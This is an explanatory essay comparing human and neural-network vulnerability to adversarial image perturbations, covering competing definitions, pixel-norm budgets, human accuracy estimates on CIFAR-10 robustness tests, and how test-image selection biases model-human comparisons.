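Whether people have adversarial examples also depends on the definition. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example causes a mistake, not a departure from human judgement. They give the comparison of deciding whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer even if most people get it wrong. If adversarial examples had to cause a departure from human judgement, people could not have them, however easily they were fooled. Requiring the change to be invisible would also rule them out, since a change that alters a person's answer has altered what the person sees, so the researchers do not require it.

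A perturbed photograph of a cat is no longer a photograph of any real object, so nothing outside the picture determines its correct label. Elsayed and colleagues use the original photograph's label, which works for tiny changes but fails when the perturbation makes the object look like something else.

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people would be vulnerable in the same sense as networks only if a tiny change could make them assign any photograph to any class chosen in advance. In their example, changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 of 255 levels, makes a standard ResNet-50 classify a picture of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of this size could make a person see a crocodile.

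They also say they would be convinced by a demonstration in which people look directly at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The 2018 experiment allowed changes more than twelve times as large as theirs and used related classes, such as cats and dogs. The later side-by-side tests included changes of only 2 levels, but people in those tests did not have to identify the object.

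Wichmann and Geirhos exclude three kinds of image that other researchers have compared with adversarial examples:

- **Hard images** cause errors without any alteration, and every visual system makes some errors.
- **Ambiguous images**, such as the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, support two readings from the start. The attacks on networks also work on photographs that are not ambiguous.
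- **Visual illusions** depend on particular arrangements, such as the shapes that suggest a triangle nobody has drawn. No known illusion can turn any chosen photograph into any chosen class.

All three exclusions rely on attacks on networks working for almost any image. This is the important practical difference between networks and people, but it is a property of the system under attack, not of a single picture. A small perturbation that made people misname one photograph would meet Wichmann and Geirhos's formal definition, even if the method failed on every other photograph. It would help to ask separately whether any adversarial examples exist for people and how many photographs an attacker could turn into one.

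Under Borji's preferred definition, an altered image is an adversarial example if its true class hasn't changed and the system misclassifies it after classifying the original correctly. The change can be any size, so rotation, blur and other visible changes count. Zhou and Firestone suggest that an ideal adversarial example is one for which people actively reject the network's label. Only 3 of the 48 fooling images in their first experiment met this standard.

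| What an adversarial example has to do | What the evidence implies about people |
|---|---|
| Make the answer differ from the original photograph's label | People have some, mainly in brief displays or when the perturbation comes from a robust network |
| Cause an error without changing the true class, by a change of any size | People have many, because heavy blur or noise makes them misname familiar objects |
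| Turn almost any photograph into any chosen class, with changes of at most 1% per value | Nobody has found a way to do this |
| Make a system give an answer that people reject | People cannot have any, by definition |

A robust network's perturbation can make a picture of a dog look like a cat. This counts as a human error under the first definition, because people no longer answer "dog", but not under the second if the altered picture really depicts a cat. Researchers who agree about every result can therefore still disagree about whether people are vulnerable, because they define errors differently. The high standard of Wichmann and Geirhos is the right one for comparing how easily people and networks can be fooled, but it would miss a weak sensitivity that both share.

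### Pixel distances and the target of 100%

Every definition that limits the size of a change needs a way to measure size. The goldfinch that became a pineapple showed that a change with a small norm can transform what people see, but a change with a large norm can also be hard to notice. Suppose a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is black on the left and white on the right. Few people would notice if the boundary moved by one pixel, but this changes 672 values across their full range. The Euclidean length of the change is √672, or about 26, slightly more than that of changing every value by 16 levels, and its maximum norm is 1, the largest possible.

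Borji makes the same point about slight rotations. Norms are still useful because anyone can compute them exactly and use them to set the same limit on changes for two networks. They become misleading when researchers assume that the same limit is equally difficult for people. Borji suggests plotting accuracy against the size of the change for several kinds of alteration. If the curves for two systems cross, either one could look more robust, depending on the limit chosen.

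Robustness tests treat 100% as a perfect score, which assumes that no change within the perturbation budget alters what the picture shows. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. Holding models to a target that people cannot reach would be an example.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates human accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 robustness test at about 90%. Three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their network had misclassified, and on average they got about 64% right. The estimate assumes that people would classify all the other images correctly.

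The estimate is rough because it relies on only three people, who also made errors on the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, but they classified those first, which may have helped them with the unaltered ones.

The researchers judged 727 of the images to be invalid because people could not reliably see the labelled object in them. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Scoring those answers as network errors makes the network seem less like people, even though its answers matched theirs.

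Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both scores were bound to rise because the researchers removed images that the network had misclassified and that people had mostly misclassified too. The gap between the two scores stayed at about 17 percentage points. Invalid images therefore do not explain why the network is less accurate than people, although they do make 100% accuracy the wrong target.

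If an attack makes people see another animal in a picture of a horse, a network must still answer "horse" to score 100% against the original labels. Among networks with scores near 100%, a higher score could therefore mean less agreement with people. Researchers could avoid this by scoring the network's answers against what people see in the attacked image.

The same study fitted equations to the results of many training runs to predict how robustness would grow with larger networks and more data. The equations predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, about the same as the human limit, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The match is striking, but the prediction extends far beyond the networks the researchers trained, and the human figure is also uncertain.

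### How the choice of images affects the ranking

Attacks can mislead researchers about which of two models is more like people, because they search for the errors of a particular model. Suppose people agree on the correct label for each of 1,000 images. Model A gets 200 of them wrong, and model B gets 100 wrong, including 40 that A also gets wrong. A third model, C, gets 150 wrong, including 60 that A also gets wrong and 45 that B also gets wrong. The table shows how often A and B match people if an experimenter keeps only the images that a given model gets wrong.

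| Images in the test | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Images that A gets wrong | 200 | 0% | 80% |
| Images that B gets wrong | 100 | 60% | 0% |
| Images that C gets wrong | 150 | 60% | 70% |

Model B is closer to people overall, but it comes last in the test built against it. The test built against C ranks the models correctly here, but C is not necessarily a neutral target. If A had been trained like C and shared 105 of its errors, A would score only 30% on this test. Using several different target models reduces the risk of a wrong ranking. The effect is large in real experiments. The four main networks of Reznik and colleagues agreed with people much less often on images made to separate them from another network than on images made with the other networks.

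A change of attack can also alter the order, as it did for the top two networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

The way researchers select test images can even create a false difference in kind between people and networks. Ullman and co-workers found that people's ability to recognize a small piece of a photograph drops suddenly when the piece becomes slightly smaller, while a network's accuracy falls gradually. According to Firestone, the researchers had chosen the pieces using tests on people. When Funke and co-workers chose pieces using tests on a network, the network's accuracy also dropped suddenly. People and the network still needed different pieces, so they probably relied on different features.

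The same problem affects a thought experiment by Wichmann and Geirhos. They imagine one set of images, made up of adversarial examples and unusual views, on which people do well and networks fail, and a second set of distorted images on which the reverse is true. They argue that the two sets could not both exist if people and networks recognised images in similar ways. But an experimenter could make two such sets for any two systems whose errors only partly overlap, including models A and B above and probably two people. The adversarial images are better evidence than the distorted ones because an attacker can make one from almost any photograph, without searching for rare failures.

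Using ordinary photographs does not solve the ranking problem. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested a common way of comparing models with people. Participants saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. The usual analysis multiplies each model's internal features by a table of weights fitted to millions of human answers, then compares how well the models predict new answers. For a model with 1,000 features, the table contains a million weights.

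Avitan and Golan tested whether this method can find the right model when they already know which one it is. They fitted 20 models to the human data and used each in turn to generate artificial answers that varied as much as real ones. They then refitted all 20 models from scratch to the artificial answers. If the method works, the model that generated the answers should predict them best.

The model that had produced the simulated answers predicted them best in fewer than 20% of the simulations with a few thousand training trials, fewer than half with 100,000, and fewer than 80% with 4.2 million. Choosing a model at random would be right 5% of the time. One version of CLIP often predicted the answers best when another model had produced them. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. More restricted fitting made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting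 people's real answers.

The problem may be worse in real studies, because the correct model is probably not among the candidates. Avitan and Golan recommend testing models on images that the models disagree about. Their argument for these controversial stimuli is good, although their simulations did not include any. Researchers can reduce the selection problem by using some models to build the images and ranking only the others.

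Xu and colleagues took another approach in 2026, comparing errors on images that nobody had built to fool a particular model. Comparing errors requires a correction for chance. If a person and a model are each right on 80% of the images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree about which are easy on 68%. A standard measure of error consistency is

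κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two agree on 84% of the images, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. It would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same images.

The researchers started with 65 combinations of distortion and severity and excluded those so severe that people could only guess, because shared errors there would be uninformative. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers ranked higher still depended on severity, so even a test without a target model does not produce a single ranking.

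This method avoids penalising one model more than the rest, but it covers only the distortions that experimenters thought of. It also relied on only four people per condition. An adversarial search can reveal a difference that nobody thought to look for. The two methods therefore work best together, with researchers using the search to find possible differences and a separate set of images to measure how common they are.

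### What a sound comparison reports

A report on an experiment that compares models with people on adversarial examples should name the models used to make the images, describe the attack, and disclose any images the researchers discarded because the attack failed. It should give the perturbation budget both as a norm and as a visible effect, for example by stating how often people notice the change. If the change is large enough to make the object look like something else, people should label the altered images without a time limit, so that readers can tell whether an answer is a mistake or correctly describes the altered image.

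A comparison of models with people should include, as controls, random noise of the same size as the perturbation and the perturbation itself flipped or mirrored. It should report the viewing time and every answer option, including whether people could answer "none of these". It should also report the noise ceiling for the same images and task, which is the highest score a model could be expected to reach given how much people disagree. This ceiling varies widely. In the odd-one-out task, the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer only 67.8% of the time, so a model that scored 65% would be close to the ceiling, though the same score would be very poor on clear photographs of common objects.

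A study comparing people with networks should also report results for networks that were not used to make the images, preferably with several designs and training methods. Suppose a perturbation aimed at "cat" raises the share of people choosing "cat" to 14%, from 11% when the perturbation is flipped as a control. If it raises the same choice from 11% to 60% in unrelated networks, people are much less sensitive to it than networks that the attacker also could not inspect. If those networks rise only to 15%, the perturbation mostly exploits a peculiarity of the network it was made for and reveals little about how people differ from networks in general.
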